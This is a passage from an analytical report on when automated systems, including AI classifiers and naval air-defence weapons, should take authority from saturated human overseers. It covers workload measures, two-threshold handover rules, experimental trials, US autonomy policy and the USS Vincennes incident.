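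Response times can mislead about the quality of a decision. An overseer may answer slowly because they are thinking carefully about a hard case, or quickly because they have stopped reading. Approval fatigue can make a person catch a smaller share of bad requests as a session goes on.

Errors are closer to what defines saturation, but counting them requires knowing the right answers. De Greef and Arciszewski point out that real operations, unlike laboratory tasks, lack an objective record of the truth. A moderation platform may learn of a wrong decision days later, when a user appeals. When errors are rare, it also takes a long time to detect a change in their rate. If a reviewer's error rate doubles from 2 to 4 per cent, the expected number of errors in fifty decisions rises from one to two, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

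Laboratory researchers often give people a small extra task and watch for a decline in their performance on it. A decline can reveal that people lack spare capacity before their main work suffers. De Greef and Arciszewski consider this method impractical at sea, where nobody would add an artificial task to a real watch.

### Neerincx's model of task load

Load can also be estimated from the work itself. A model that Neerincx published in 2003 uses three factors:

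- **Time occupied** is the share of the available time that the work fills.
- **Level of information processing** is how much thought the work needs. Routine reactions need the least, following rules needs more, and reasoning through an unfamiliar problem needs the most.
- **Task-set switching** is how often the person has to turn to a different task or object, since each change takes time and effort.

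A person is at risk of overload when all three factors are high, and of underload when all three are low, because boredom can reduce attention.

The Dutch naval version estimates the factors from the tracks around the ship. With more tracks, the crew is busy for more of the time and switches between tasks more often. Unknown, suspect and hostile tracks get extra weight because they need more thought, though how much more is partly a matter of judgement. In 2007, de Greef and Arciszewski put hostile tracks at the middle level, where people follow rules. In their later chapter, they counted them among the most demanding, because the crew still has to judge whether a hostile track really intends to attack.

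A load model can give a warning before anyone falls behind. The ship's software already calculates each track's course and speed, so it could project how many tracks will enter an officer's sector in the next few minutes. But the estimate is the same for a rested expert and an exhausted beginner, and it leaves out work the software doesn't record, such as a conversation with the captain.

De Greef and Arciszewski tested the model with 18 university students at a simplified warship workstation. The students had to classify and identify every aircraft and vessel within 38 nautical miles and destroy any that dived toward the ship. Each student worked through an easy, a normal and a hard scenario and rated the workload from one to five every 100 seconds.

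| Scenario | Tracks | Tracks behaving in a hostile way |
|---|---|---|
| Underload | 9 | 1 |
| Normal load | 19 | 7 |
| Overload | 34 | 16 |

Reported workload rose significantly at each step. This supports using track counts to estimate load, at least for beginners and for large differences. Because the total number of tracks and the number of hostile tracks rose together, the experiment could not show how much each contributed, or whether the three factors have separate effects.

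Rusnock (2013), in *Simulation-based Cognitive Workload Modeling And Evaluation Of Adaptive Automation*, found further support in a different task, in which one operator watched for threats in reports from several unmanned vehicles. A simulation of the operator's tasks predicted workload better than many bodily measures. As in the Dutch experiment, though, accuracy was measured against what people said about their own workload.

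### The Dutch hybrid measure

De Greef and Arciszewski concluded that no single measure was reliable enough, so they combined the load estimate with the officer's response times and the gap between the officer's labels and the machine's. The gap tends to grow when new information arrives and the officer has not had time to reconsider earlier labels.

The load estimate shows how much work is coming, while the response times and the gap show whether the officer is keeping up. If all three rise together, the officer is probably saturated. If the estimated load is high but the officer still answers quickly and the gap is small, the officer is coping and may not need help. If the gap grows when there are few tracks, it needs another explanation, such as a distraction or a fault in the machine.

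The last possibility is the main weakness of the measure, which assumes that the machine's picture is right. Suppose a software fault makes the machine label airliners as suspect. The officer correctly keeps them as neutral, so the gap widens, and the trigger treats this as a sign of overload. It could then give the faulty machine authority over those same airliners. The measure can also miss overload, because an officer who accepts every label the machine suggests has no gap, however little he or she has checked.

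A designer can limit this risk by having someone review a sample of past disagreements to find out who was right. Without that review, a wide gap shows only that one of the two needs attention.

### Why reported workload can stay the same

A more realistic trial of the hybrid measure involved four warfare officers and four assistant warfare officers of the Royal Netherlands Navy. Each worked alone at an advanced workstation, identifying tracks and defending the ship while steering it and directing a helicopter. The scenarios lasted about 20 minutes. Some involved conventional air and surface warfare, and others involved catching smugglers among civilian traffic, with a possible terrorist attack. Every 80 seconds the participants rated their workload from one to five, and the researchers counted a missing answer as a five.

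Participants did worse in the smuggling scenarios, which contained a larger share of ambiguous tracks. They left more tracks pending, took longer to respond to identification signals, and had more signals waiting. The extra waiting signals came mostly in the first few minutes, when the scenarios differed most in ambiguous tracks. Yet reported workload did not differ significantly between the two kinds of scenario.

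De Greef and Arciszewski explain this with a theory by Veltman and Jansen, who hold that people can meet rising demands either by trying harder or by lowering their goals, for example by slowing down, skipping less important tasks, or accepting work that is good enough. The participants seem to have concentrated on a smaller area around the ship and left more distant contacts unidentified. This kept their effort comfortable but increased the risk to the ship. One said he should have reported an overload for long stretches, because he had left part of the job unfinished. Holding back effort is sensible on a real watch, which lasts eight hours and may become harder at any point.

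With only eight participants, the trial could have missed a real difference in ratings, especially because all the scenarios were meant to be demanding. The researchers also designed it for another purpose, to compare adaptive automation with none. But the decline in performance and the officer's remark fit the explanation that people quietly dropped part of the job.

A trigger for giving the AI more authority should not depend on self-report alone. If overseers lower their goals until the work feels manageable, their workload ratings can stay in the middle of the scale while decisions go unmade, and the trigger will not fire. De Greef and Arciszewski recommend including at least some performance measures. A report of overload is still useful, because the person probably needs help, but a comfortable rating does not rule out saturation.

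Performance measures also need care, because the same rate of unanswered signals could mean saturation in one job and good priorities in another. The warfare officers left more signals unanswered than their assistants did, mainly in the smuggling scenarios. De Greef and Arciszewski suggest that the officers were concentrating on the hard cases and leaving the easy ones to an assistant, as they would on a real ship. A designer may therefore need a separate threshold for each role.

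Self-report also has practical problems. Asking people to rate their workload interrupts them, and asking afterwards relies on memory. Schliemann-Haug and colleagues report that on a night passage through the Strait of Gibraltar, researchers counted 163 alarms on a ship's bridge, but the officers guessed 50 to 70. Lloyd's Register reports that engineering officers on a large cruise ship estimated 22 alarms an hour when the average was 105. The bridge officers called their passage quiet, so the alarms may have taken them little effort. But anyone who used interviews to set an alarm threshold would have started from a figure far too low.

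### Bodily signals and real-time estimates

Sensors can record heart rate, pupil size, skin conductance or brain activity without the person having to answer questions. These signals change with effort and stress, but usually lag behind a rise in workload. They do not show whether the person is deciding well. Someone working harder to meet a higher demand may have a raised heart rate and make no mistakes.

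Some signals are ambiguous even as measures of effort. *Comparing Eye-Tracking Metrics with the Driver Activity Load Index* describes an experiment with the video game Pong in which players' pupils were widest at moderate difficulty. A narrower pupil could therefore mean that the game was too easy or too hard, and a trigger for giving the AI more authority should respond to those two cases in opposite ways.

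Physiological measures have had mixed results in realistic tasks. *Human limits in next-generation fighter aviation* reports that brain activity, heart rate and skin conductance explained only 2.2 per cent of the variation in 14 F-16 pilots' own workload ratings during a simulated mission. *Heart Rate Variability and Body Motion as Digital Biomarkers of Task Workload* describes better results with 72 US Air Force clinicians in simulated medical flights. Heart and motion measures clearly distinguished working from resting, but only one, based on the variation between successive heartbeats, tracked the mental demand the clinicians reported. A trigger for giving the AI more authority needs to distinguish busy overseers from saturated ones, which is harder than distinguishing busy from resting.

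Records of the work itself may be more useful than sensors on the body. *Continuous Assessment of Mental Workload During Complex Human–Machine Interaction* (Roques, Keriven Serpollet and colleagues, 2025) recorded nine professional helicopter pilots in a highly realistic simulator, but had to discard two pilots' data because of faulty sensors. A program estimated whether workload was high or low from 76 measures of the pilot's body, the helicopter's state and the pilot's use of the controls. It scored 0.84 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Flight data and control movements each predicted workload better than bodily signals, although combining all three worked best.

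This is encouraging for designers because most systems already log what their users do. But the program learned from the pilots' own ratings, so if pilots reported a comfortable workload while dropping parts of the task, as the Dutch officers apparently did, it would learn to classify that state as comfortable. It was also less accurate during tasks that the flight data did not capture.

Newer methods are meant to be faster or less intrusive. *A Vision Based Framework Integrating Attention and Action Cues* (2026) uses a depth camera to estimate the workload of people assembling products with a robot, so they do not have to wear sensors. Such methods are still some way from general use. *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* (2026), a survey of research on industrial workers, reports that no reliable method yet exists for assessing mental workload across different workplaces, and that practical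 tools for monitoring it in real time are critically lacking.

*One size does not fit all* classifies pilots' workload from as little as 12 seconds of bodily data and proposes switching on automation when the estimate passes a threshold. A short window reduces the delay but creates more chances for error. A system that made a new estimate every 12 seconds would make 300 an hour. If 1 per cent of them wrongly indicated overload, the system could take authority three times an hour from a person who was coping.

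## Setting the rules for taking control and giving it back

To use workload as a trigger, someone must set the level at which the machine takes authority and the level at which it gives it back. The simplest choice is one number for both. For example, a platform could stop human review of some posts when more than fifty are waiting and resume it when the queue is back to fifty. On a busy day the queue will hover around that number, and control will flip back and forth. A thermostat avoids the same problem by turning the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21. Engineers call this use of separate thresholds hysteresis.

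### The two-threshold rule

Chu and Rouse's computer compared N, its weighted count of waiting events, with an upper threshold M and a lower threshold m. If engines have priority 3 and navigation has priority 1, for example, one engine event and two navigation events give N = 5. The rule then has two steps:

1. When a new event arrives, switch the computer on if N exceeds M.
2. When the pilot or the computer finishes dealing with an event, switch the computer off if N is below m.

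An invented example shows why the rule needs the second threshold. Two events are waiting at the start, and every event has priority 1. The computer turns on when more than two events are waiting. With one shared threshold, it turns off as soon as the number falls back to two, whereas with separate thresholds it stays on until nothing is waiting.

| Second | What happens | Events waiting | Shared threshold | Separate thresholds |
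|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Event arrives | 3 | On | On |
| 6 | Event finished | 2 | Off | On |
| 9 | Event arrives | 3 | On | On |
| 14 | Event finished | 2 | Off | On |
| 17 | Event arrives | 3 | On | On |
| 22 | Event finished | 2 | Off | On |
| 28 | Event finished | 1 | Off | On |
| 34 | Event finished | 0 | Off | Off |

Control switches six times in 22 seconds under the shared threshold, but only twice in 34 seconds under the separate thresholds. For simplicity, the table uses the same events under both rules, though a computer that stayed on would clear the queue sooner. Frequent switching also wastes most of the computer's time in control. Chu and Rouse's computer gave up to four seconds' notice before taking a task, which would leave it one or two seconds to work in each period.

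The idea came from mathematical research on queues. *Pilot Interaction with Automated Airborne Decision Making Systems* (Rouse, Chu and colleagues, 1976) reviews models of when to turn a server on and off, where a server is whoever or whatever handles the waiting items. Several of these models assign a penalty to switching the server, running it and keeping items waiting. The policy with the lowest total penalty then has two thresholds, because switching is worthwhile only if the server has enough work ahead of it. One of the models sets its threshold by the total amount of unfinished work instead of the number of items. This can do better than a count, but the operator has to know how long each item will take.

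Chu and Rouse acknowledged that leaving the computer on all the time would be the best policy if running and switching it carried no penalty. They wanted a load threshold because a pilot with enough time would probably do the tasks better than the computer, and because people with too little to do become less vigilant. A designer who has no such reason to keep people in charge when the load is low does not need a load threshold, since the machine could do the work all the time.

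### How far apart to set the thresholds

The gap between the thresholds determines how often control changes hands. Take the moderation platform with five reviewers. When every post goes to a person, the queue grows by four posts a minute. When the classifier alone decides every post below a safety cap of 0.30, people receive 4.2 posts a minute and can clear six, so the queue shrinks by 1.8 a minute. If the classifier takes over at 50 waiting posts and hands back at 20, one full cycle takes

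(50 − 20) × (1/1.8 + 1/4) ≈ 24 minutes

The queue falls for about 17 of those minutes and grows for about seven. Control changes hands twice per cycle, or about five times an hour. With a gap of only five posts, a cycle would last four minutes and control would change hands 30 times an hour. Real arrivals are less regular, which would add more switches when the gap is small.

Widening the gap does not change the share of time the classifier is in charge. In this example the share is about 69 per cent for any gap, because it depends only on how fast the queue grows and shrinks.

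### Where to set the upper threshold

The right value of M depends on what else the overseer has to do. Chu and Rouse simulated 10,000 events to find thresholds that would keep the pilot busy about 70 per cent of the time. Each subsystem produced about one event a minute at the low arrival rate and about two at the high rate. The computer worked as fast as the pilot and switched off when no events were waiting.

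| Who is flying the aircraft | M at the low rate | M at the high rate |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot | 7 | 3 |
| Pilot | 3 | 1 |

The model seems to allow only one waiting event per subsystem. If so, the count could never exceed six, and a threshold of seven would keep the computer off. That would fit the target, since a pilot with few events and a working autopilot is probably busy less than 70 per cent of the time without help. Chu and Rouse proposed calculating such thresholds in advance and storing them in a table, so the aircraft could look up the right one as conditions changed.

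Changing a threshold may have no effect over a wide range of values, then a large effect at some point. Rusnock simulated an operator who watched a video feed for threats and a map for changes, with a machine that took over the map when the operator's workload score reached a threshold. In one scenario of medium difficulty, every threshold from 10 to 24 gave an average workload of about 11.7, and every threshold from 25 to 40 gave about 13.7. The jump probably occurs because each task in the model adds a fixed amount to the score, so the score can take only certain values. A designer who tried only thresholds of 10 and 20 would wrongly conclude that the choice did not matter.

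### Chu and Rouse's trial

In Chu and Rouse's trial, eight students completed sixteen runs each. In the runs where the autopilot could fail, the fixed version of the rule kept M at 3, while the adaptive version lowered M to 1 whenever the autopilot had failed and the student was flying by hand.

At the high arrival rate, students working alone took 19.0 seconds on average to finish handling an event after it appeared. The delay fell to 15.5 seconds with the fixed threshold and 13.3 with the adaptive one. The standard deviation fell more sharply, from 21.2 seconds to 11.6 and then 8.3, so very long delays became much rarer. In a cockpit, having fewer very long delays may matter more than a shorter average delay.

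The computer helped more when the workload was heavier. With few events and a reliable autopilot, the average delay was 9.7 seconds without the computer and 9.8 with it. With many events and no autopilot, the computer reduced the delay from 27.8 seconds to 19.2. It did not make the students fly more accurately. They reported less effort when they had help, but the adaptive rule did not significantly reduce it further. Chu and Rouse suggest that students who were struggling to restore the autopilot did not notice that the computer was helping more often.

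Chu and Rouse built the computer never to raise a false alarm, miss an event or take a wrong action, so switching it on earlier could only reduce delays. A designer whose machine makes mistakes would have to weigh them against the delay, as the cost rule does, and would usually set a higher M.

### Requiring a bad reading to last

A single bad reading may be chance, so a rule can require bad readings to persist before the machine takes over. Montgomery (2001) tested this with 18 students in *Effects of Selected Task Performance Criteria at Initiating Adaptive Task Reallocations*. The students kept the water in two reservoirs between set levels while watching four gauges and clicking on a bar whenever one turned red. A computer could take over the gauges.

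Under an absolute rule, the student's performance only had to cross a threshold, for example when a reservoir went outside its limits. Under a relative rule, performance had to keep declining past the threshold for two consecutive screen updates. Montgomery's example is a reservoir that stays outside its limits for two updates, so in practice the relative rule was more a test of whether a problem lasted than of whether it was getting worse.

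| | Absolute rule | Relative rule |
|---|---|---|
| Updates with the gauges automated | 57 | 45 |
| Gauge warnings dealt with | 93.1% | 91.5% |
| Points earned | 1,377 | 1,577 |

The scoring favoured the relative rule, because students earned points for resetting a gauge themselves and nothing when the computer did so. Once Montgomery gave credit for the computer's resets, the difference in points was no longer significant. The results still modestly support waiting, because the relative rule used the computer about a fifth less while missing only slightly more gauge warnings, and under some conditions the students also controlled the reservoirs better.

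Waiting also delays help that a person needs. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007) warn in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* that performance measures can take from tens of seconds to many minutes to respond. If a rule is based on such a measure, there may not be time for a second reading.

### Keeping the machine on for a minimum time

A rule can also prevent flipping by keeping the machine in charge for a minimum time. Rusnock compared this with a lower hand-back threshold in her simulation. In both cases, the machine took over the map when the workload score reached 24. The table gives the results for the medium-difficulty scenario.

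| When the machine hands the map back | Average workload |
|---|---|
| No machine help at all | 14.3 |
| As soon as the score is below 24 | 11.6 |
| As soon as the score is below 10 | 11.5 |
| As soon as the score is below 5 | 9.7 |
| Below 24, after at least 1 second | 8.9 |
| Below 24, after at least 5 seconds | 6.8 |
| Below 24, after at least 30 seconds | 5.0 |

Lowering the hand-back threshold from 24 to 10 made almost no difference, but a one-second minimum reduced workload considerably. The likely explanation is that the score drops once the machine takes the map, because the operator then has only the video feed to watch. The rule treats this drop as recovery and returns the map, which pushes the score up again.

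Any trigger that measures a person's current load can cancel itself in this way. A designer can avoid this by estimating the load the person would have after the hand-back, including the work the machine is now doing. A count of waiting items has less of this problem, because the machine's help shortens the queue only when an item has been dealt with.

With longer minimum times, the simulated operator spent less time watching the map and spotted fewer of the changes. Rusnock used both as measures of awareness, and concluded that a minimum time better reduces workload while a lower hand-back threshold better preserves awareness. But both measures concerned the task the machine had taken over, so some decline was unavoidable. The best minimum time also depends on the work. Most of the gain in her simulation came within ten seconds, but a moderation queue takes many minutes to shrink.

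### Adaptive help compared with help at a fixed time

The main argument for load triggers is that help does more good when it comes in response to a person's need. *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser, 2009) tested this with 16 people who each supervised a simulated drone and a ground robot. They identified targets for the drone, rerouted the robot around obstacles and answered radio messages. They also pressed a key whenever they noticed that a unit had moved on a map.

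Each mission lasted five minutes. In the static condition, a program took over target identification from everyone halfway through. In the adaptive condition, it took over at the same point only if the person had noticed fewer than half of the four map changes so far.

| Condition | Map changes noticed in the second half | Reported workload, 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| No program | 22.6% | 42.5 |
| Static | 42.9% | 32.5 |
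| Adaptive | 57.8% | 23.8 |

The adaptive condition did clearly better on both measures. Parasuraman and colleagues credit its sensitivity to differences between people and to changes in the same person, but the program took over in 60 of the 64 adaptive missions, including every mission at the higher workload. The two conditions therefore gave people almost the same help at the same time. The statistical results were also the same when the researchers left out the people who had not received the program's help. Something other than selective timing must explain most of the 15-point difference in map changes noticed, so this is weak evidence for load triggers, although it is good evidence that the help was useful. A threshold that triggered in about half the missions would have been a better test.

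Four map changes are also very few to judge someone by. A person who notices half of all changes on average will, by chance alone, notice fewer than two of four about 31 per cent of the time.

Another experiment more clearly separated the effect of the timing from the effect of the help itself. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo describe how Hilburn and colleagues gave military air traffic controllers a tool for planning aircraft descents. Pupil and heart measurements indicated a lower workload when the tool came on only in heavy traffic than when it was available all the time or only in light traffic. This supports giving help when demand is high, but the tool came on in response to the traffic, not to how well the controller was coping.

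### What each switch costs

A change of control takes effort even when it makes the work easier. Rowan (2023), in *Model-Based Assessment of Adaptive Automation's Unintended Consequences*, studied this at the Naval Postgraduate School in California. In the last of three studies, 40 participants, nearly all military officers, spent 20 minutes on simulated flight tasks. One task, tracking a target with a joystick, switched between manual and automatic control at five-minute marks.

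Automatic tracking lowered workload overall, but pupil size and participants' own ratings indicated that workload stayed raised for up to 30 seconds after a switch. Fifteen of the 40 participants did not immediately notice that tracking was automatic, despite six visible or audible cues and training that covered the change. Rowan found no significant change in performance around the switches, although the software recorded performance only as five-second averages.

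Control switched on a timer, so the study does not show what happens when it switches because someone is saturated. A person who is already behind may well take longer to adjust or miss the cues more often.

If each switch takes 30 seconds of extra effort, switching would take up about two and a half minutes an hour on the moderation platform with a 30-post gap, and 15 minutes with a five-post gap. Rowan's figure also suggests a lower limit for the minimum duration, because control should not change again while people are still adjusting to the last change.

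### Who throws the switch

If the machine decides when to take or return control, busy people don't have to ask for help, but Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo warn that people may find the switching unpredictable or refuse to accept it. Montgomery compared switching by the computer, switching by the student, and a compromise in which the computer signals when to switch and the student presses the key.

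| Who switches the gauges | Updates with the gauges automated | Gauge warnings dealt with |
|---|---|---|
| The student, in both directions | 20 | 86% |
| The computer takes over, the student takes back | 63 | 95% |
| The computer signals, the student switches in both directions | 39 | 90% |

Students used the computer least when the choice was entirely theirs, and more gauge warnings went unanswered. This fits Rouse's argument for letting the machine start the handover, but the scoring also discouraged students from asking for help. The computer kept the gauges longest when it took them over itself and left the student to take them back, so people may be slow to reclaim work that a machine is doing well.

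An earlier experiment by Montgomery with 17 students included a fully automatic arrangement, in which the computer switched control in both directions. Under that arrangement, students mistakenly pressed a gauge key in 9.4 per cent of the updates when the computer had the gauges, compared with 6.1 per cent when they took the gauges back themselves and 1.4 per cent when they controlled both switches. In the later experiment, where students pressed the key after a signal, switching in both directions no longer produced more of these mistakes than switching in one. The two experiments used different students and slightly different tasks, but it is plausible that people remember who is in control better when they have made the change themselves.

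For early systems, Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo recommend leaving authority with the operator. The machine can either ask permission to take over or announce that it will take over unless the operator objects. These methods are similar when the operator is attentive but very different when the operator is saturated. A machine that needs permission can't help someone who is too busy to answer, while one that proceeds when nobody objects will take over from anyone who misses its message. Rowan's results show how easily people miss such messages. The recommendation makes an exception for specific responses that protect the crew, which the machine could start without permission.

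Another possibility is prior agreement, where the operator decides before the work starts which tasks the machine will take over and under what conditions. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo cite the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, an aid for US Army helicopter pilots, as an example. The machine still starts the handover, but a person has chosen the conditions when there was time to think about them. The operator has nothing extra to do during a surge and knows what to expect. This also answers part of Billings and Woods's objection about responsibility, because a person decided to hand over the tasks. But nobody can foresee every condition. An agreement that suits an ordinary surge may be dangerous when the machine is also failing, so it should specify when it no longer applies.

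### What a written rule needs

A rule for handing over authority has to settle eight things. The example is a possible rule for the moderation platform with five reviewers.

| Item | What the rule must settle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | What to count, and over what period | Posts waiting for review, averaged over two minutes |
| Threshold | Which readings give and return authority | Above 50 to take over, below 20 to hand back |
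| Minimum duration | How long control stays put after a change | Five minutes |
| Scope | Which decisions the machine may make | New posts with a risk score below 0.30 |
| Notice | Who learns of the change, when and how | A tone and a banner 30 seconds ahead; the banner stays up |
| Override | Who can stop the machine | Any reviewer can reclaim a post; the shift manager can end the handover |
| Expiry | When authority ends unless someone renews it | After one hour |
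| Hand-back | Who confirms it, and what they receive | The shift manager confirms; reviewers receive a list of what the classifier decided |

Some of these items can conflict, so the rule should also include an order of precedence. An override should end the handover even if the minimum duration has not passed. If the classifier becomes less reliable, the scope should shrink at once, because the safety cap must be lowered.

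The expiry time should be based on how long a normal handover takes. Here the queue takes about 17 minutes to fall from 50 to 20, so if a handover is still running after an hour, something has changed, such as a rise in posts or the absence of a reviewer. If authority lapsed then, every new post would go to people who are still saturated. The platform could instead hold new posts until the shift manager decides what to do, though a crew under missile attack could not wait in this way.

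Giving control back is easy to neglect, and the trials offer little guidance on it. In Parasuraman and colleagues' experiment, the program stayed on until the mission ended, while Chu and Rouse's computer returned control to the pilot only when the queue was empty. The moderators would get back 20 waiting posts and a list of roughly 100 that the classifier had decided alone. If the rule required them to check the whole list, they would have about 120 posts to review, which is above the threshold of 50, and the classifier would take over again. Checking one in ten would add only about ten posts.

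## Naval air defence: authorising automatic fire in advance

A warship's crew may have far less time than a moderation platform, which can take a quarter of an hour to clear its queue. If the crew first sees an anti-ship missile at 25 kilometres, flying at 300 metres a second, it will arrive in 83 seconds. A single officer who has to approve every shot and needs ten seconds for each decision can make at most eight decisions before impact.

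Even eight is optimistic. If eight missiles arrive together, they will be one kilometre away when the officer finishes the last decision, and the ship's own interceptors need time to fly out and meet them. Let r be the shortest distance from the ship at which an interception is still safe, v the missile's speed and u the interceptor's speed. The crew has to fire before the missile comes closer than

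r(1 + v/u)

because the missile keeps approaching while the interceptor covers the distance r. The table assumes, for illustration, that r is 6 kilometres and u is 900 metres a second.

| Missile first seen at | Missile speed | Time to impact | Time left to fire | Ten-second decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 km | 300 m/s | 83 s | 57 s | 5 |
| 25 km | 1,000 m/s | 25 s | 12 s | 1 |
| 8 km | 300 m/s | 27 s | None | 0 |

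The faster missile flies at about three times the speed of sound. In *Trust in the Machine* (2019), US Navy Commander Christi Montgomery describes a fictional attack at that speed on an American destroyer in the South China Sea. The crew has less than five seconds between the general alarm and impact.

The short detection range in the last row is also plausible, because temperature, humidity and sea state bend and absorb radar energy. Filipoff reports in *How the Fleet Forgot to Fight, Pt. 4* that the distance at which the Navy's main air-defence radar established a firm track varied by a factor of three to four across twenty live-fire exercises. After missile attacks on American ships in the Red Sea in 2016, the Navy's surface-warfare development centre said that the effect of local conditions on the combat system was perhaps the most significant lesson. Until then, the Navy's best knowledge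 of these effects had come from simulations and from exercises off Virginia and southern California. A crew that plans on 57 seconds may therefore have none, and can be sure of firing in time only if the shot is authorised before the missile appears.

### Doctrine statements, modes and switches

Aegis, the combat system on US Navy cruisers and destroyers, can go from detection to launch without human action. It follows doctrine statements, if-then rules that the crew writes and loads. The rules refer to a track's range, bearing, altitude, speed and course, how close it will pass to the ship, and how it answers an electronic challenge meant to distinguish friend from foe. An invented example is "If an air track is within 20 kilometres, is flying faster than 250 metres a second, will pass within two kilometres of the ship and gives no friendly reply, engage it."

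Crews write these statements before a deployment, using what they know about the threats in the region, and should revise them when the ship moves to another region. The crew therefore decides to fire on a type of target days or weeks in advance, with time to think. This is a form of prior agreement, like the one between helicopter pilots and the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate.

But authorising fire in advance works only if the crew can predict what the rules will do. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, says that older systems such as Aegis and Patriot are, in principle, fully predictable, because the same input always gives the same output. In practice, the Aegis operators Montgomery interviewed distrusted the automatic functions, partly because they did not understand how the doctrine statements interacted. Suppose a second statement protects every track in a certain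 air corridor, and a missile flies down that corridor. Whether Aegis fires depends on which statement takes precedence, and an operator who does not know cannot sensibly decide in advance to let it fire. The operators also knew that the radar sometimes reports contacts that do not exist and misses real ones.

Montgomery reports that the Navy therefore puts a person between detection and firing. The crew writes this step into the doctrine statements, and a key-operated Fire Inhibit Switch can disable the missile launchers. By custom, the commanding officer decides whether to use lethal force, and may delegate some responsibilities to the officers running the air defence.

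Phalanx, a radar-guided gun for missiles that get past the ship's interceptors, leaves even less time for approval because it fires only in the last couple of kilometres. At 300 metres a second, a missile covers two kilometres in under seven seconds, less than the officer in the example needs for one decision. The crew decides whether to put the gun in automatic mode. In that mode, its radar and computer check whether an object is approaching in a threatening way, and the gun fires without a separate order for each target.

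Patriot, the US Army's land-based equivalent of Aegis, has two main modes, described in *Patriot Wars* (2017) by John Hawley, an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years of work on Patriot and other Army air defences. In semi-automatic mode, the system won't fire until an operator authorises the engagement. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, as at the veto level of the Dutch design. In either mode, an operator can abort the interceptor in flight.

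| System | What the automatic function checks | Who turns it on |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis | Range, course, speed, altitude and identity | The ship's crew, under the commanding officer |
| Phalanx | Whether an object is approaching in a threatening way | The ship's crew |
| Patriot | Speed, altitude and, for aircraft, the transponder signal | The crew, within limits set by higher command |

None of these checks includes the crew's workload. In Hawley's and Montgomery's accounts, people choose the mode according to the kind of attack they expect, and the machine then responds to the target. Designers and commanders presume that the crew will be saturated, and use the target's speed, range and type as a proxy for saturation. Much about these systems is classified, so some fleet could have a workload trigger that the public doesn't know about. But the Dutch trigger, the naval workload trigger that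 researchers have described in most detail, has operated only in simulations.

### The Dutch range-based safety net

The Dutch deadline trigger operates separately from the workload trigger. It activates when a track crosses a critical range before the crew has dealt with it. De Greef and Arciszewski call it a safety net and intend it for exceptional cases. If the workload trigger worked perfectly, the officer would always have enough attention to spare and would never need the deadline trigger.

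Some of the critical ranges depend on the limits of the ship's weapons, most importantly the minimum range, inside which a weapon no longer works. In the earlier example, the crew must fire at a 300-metre-a-second missile before it comes within eight kilometres. A safety net set at 11 kilometres would give the crew 47 seconds to act, then the machine ten seconds.

A single fixed range would fail against a faster missile. At 1,000 metres a second, the last useful chance to fire comes at 12.7 kilometres, so automatic fire set to begin at 11 kilometres would start too late. A designer should set the threshold in seconds remaining and have the software convert it into a range for each track.

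If the safety net checks only whether someone has engaged a track, it cannot distinguish a crew that has forgotten the track from one that has decided to hold fire. The design could include a "hold" command that records a refusal, so that the machine acts only when nobody has made a decision. It should also limit what the machine can do without a person. The net has one critical range for identifying a track and another for engaging it. If the crew misses both, the machine could label an airliner hostile and later fire on it because of that label. Requiring a person to confirm the identity of anything that is not clearly a missile would prevent this, though it would delay firing when the crew has forgotten a track.

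De Greef and Arciszewski's experiments dealt with workload, so they provide no evidence of how often a safety net would act wrongly.

### Time-critical and saturation attacks in US policy

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, requires three senior officials to approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the military fields them. It exempts certain weapons that operators supervise, including those used "for local defense to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks".

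A weapon qualifies for the exemption only if it targets materiel, meaning equipment such as missiles and aircraft rather than people. It must defend either a staffed installation or a crewed ship, vehicle or other platform. An operator must also be able to end an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. The exemption removes only the senior review. The weapon must still pass realistic testing and a legal review, and allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

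In the directive, "saturation" describes an attack, whereas elsewhere in this discussion it describes the overseers. The directive does not define a saturation attack, but in ordinary military use the term means an attack with more weapons at once than the defence can handle. The directive does not require anyone to measure how busy the crew is. A single fast missile can qualify as a time-critical attack even if the crew has nothing else to do. Being overwhelmed by radio messages does not meet the condition. In the terms used for triggers, the provision presumes a deadline or an excess of targets.

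The exemption also applies to a weapon's intended use, which defence officials settle long before any particular attack. Commanders need specific approval to use the weapon outside the exempt categories. This makes the exemption narrower than a general rule that machines may take over when people are busy.

The January 2023 text was still the latest version in March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* dates to 5 June 2026, ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. In late July, Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* described the update as still pending. Anyone relying on the exemption should check the wording above against the current directive.

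The memorandum requires military AI to be controllable, which it defines as people being able to monitor a system and take corrective action. It does not specify how many seconds a person needs to do that. In April 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement. In five seconds, a missile flying at 300 metres a second would come 1.5 kilometres closer, and one flying at 1,000 metres a second would come 5 kilometres closer. The group would exempt time-critical defensive systems, which avoids this problem, but the rule would then not protect aircraft from most of the automatic functions described here.

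### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, while fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The crew mistook the airliner for an attacking F-14 fighter and reported that it was descending toward them, although Aegis had recorded it climbing. The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that Aegis had worked as designed. It attributed the mistakes to stress, fixation on the task, and the crew unconsciously distorting the data to fit the attack they expected.

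The captain authorised the shot, so the engagement was not automatic. He decided to fire about three minutes and forty seconds after learning that the aircraft might be a threat. That is far longer than in the missile example, but he was also directing a gun battle. The investigation recommended a study of how stress affects people on ships with such complex combat systems.

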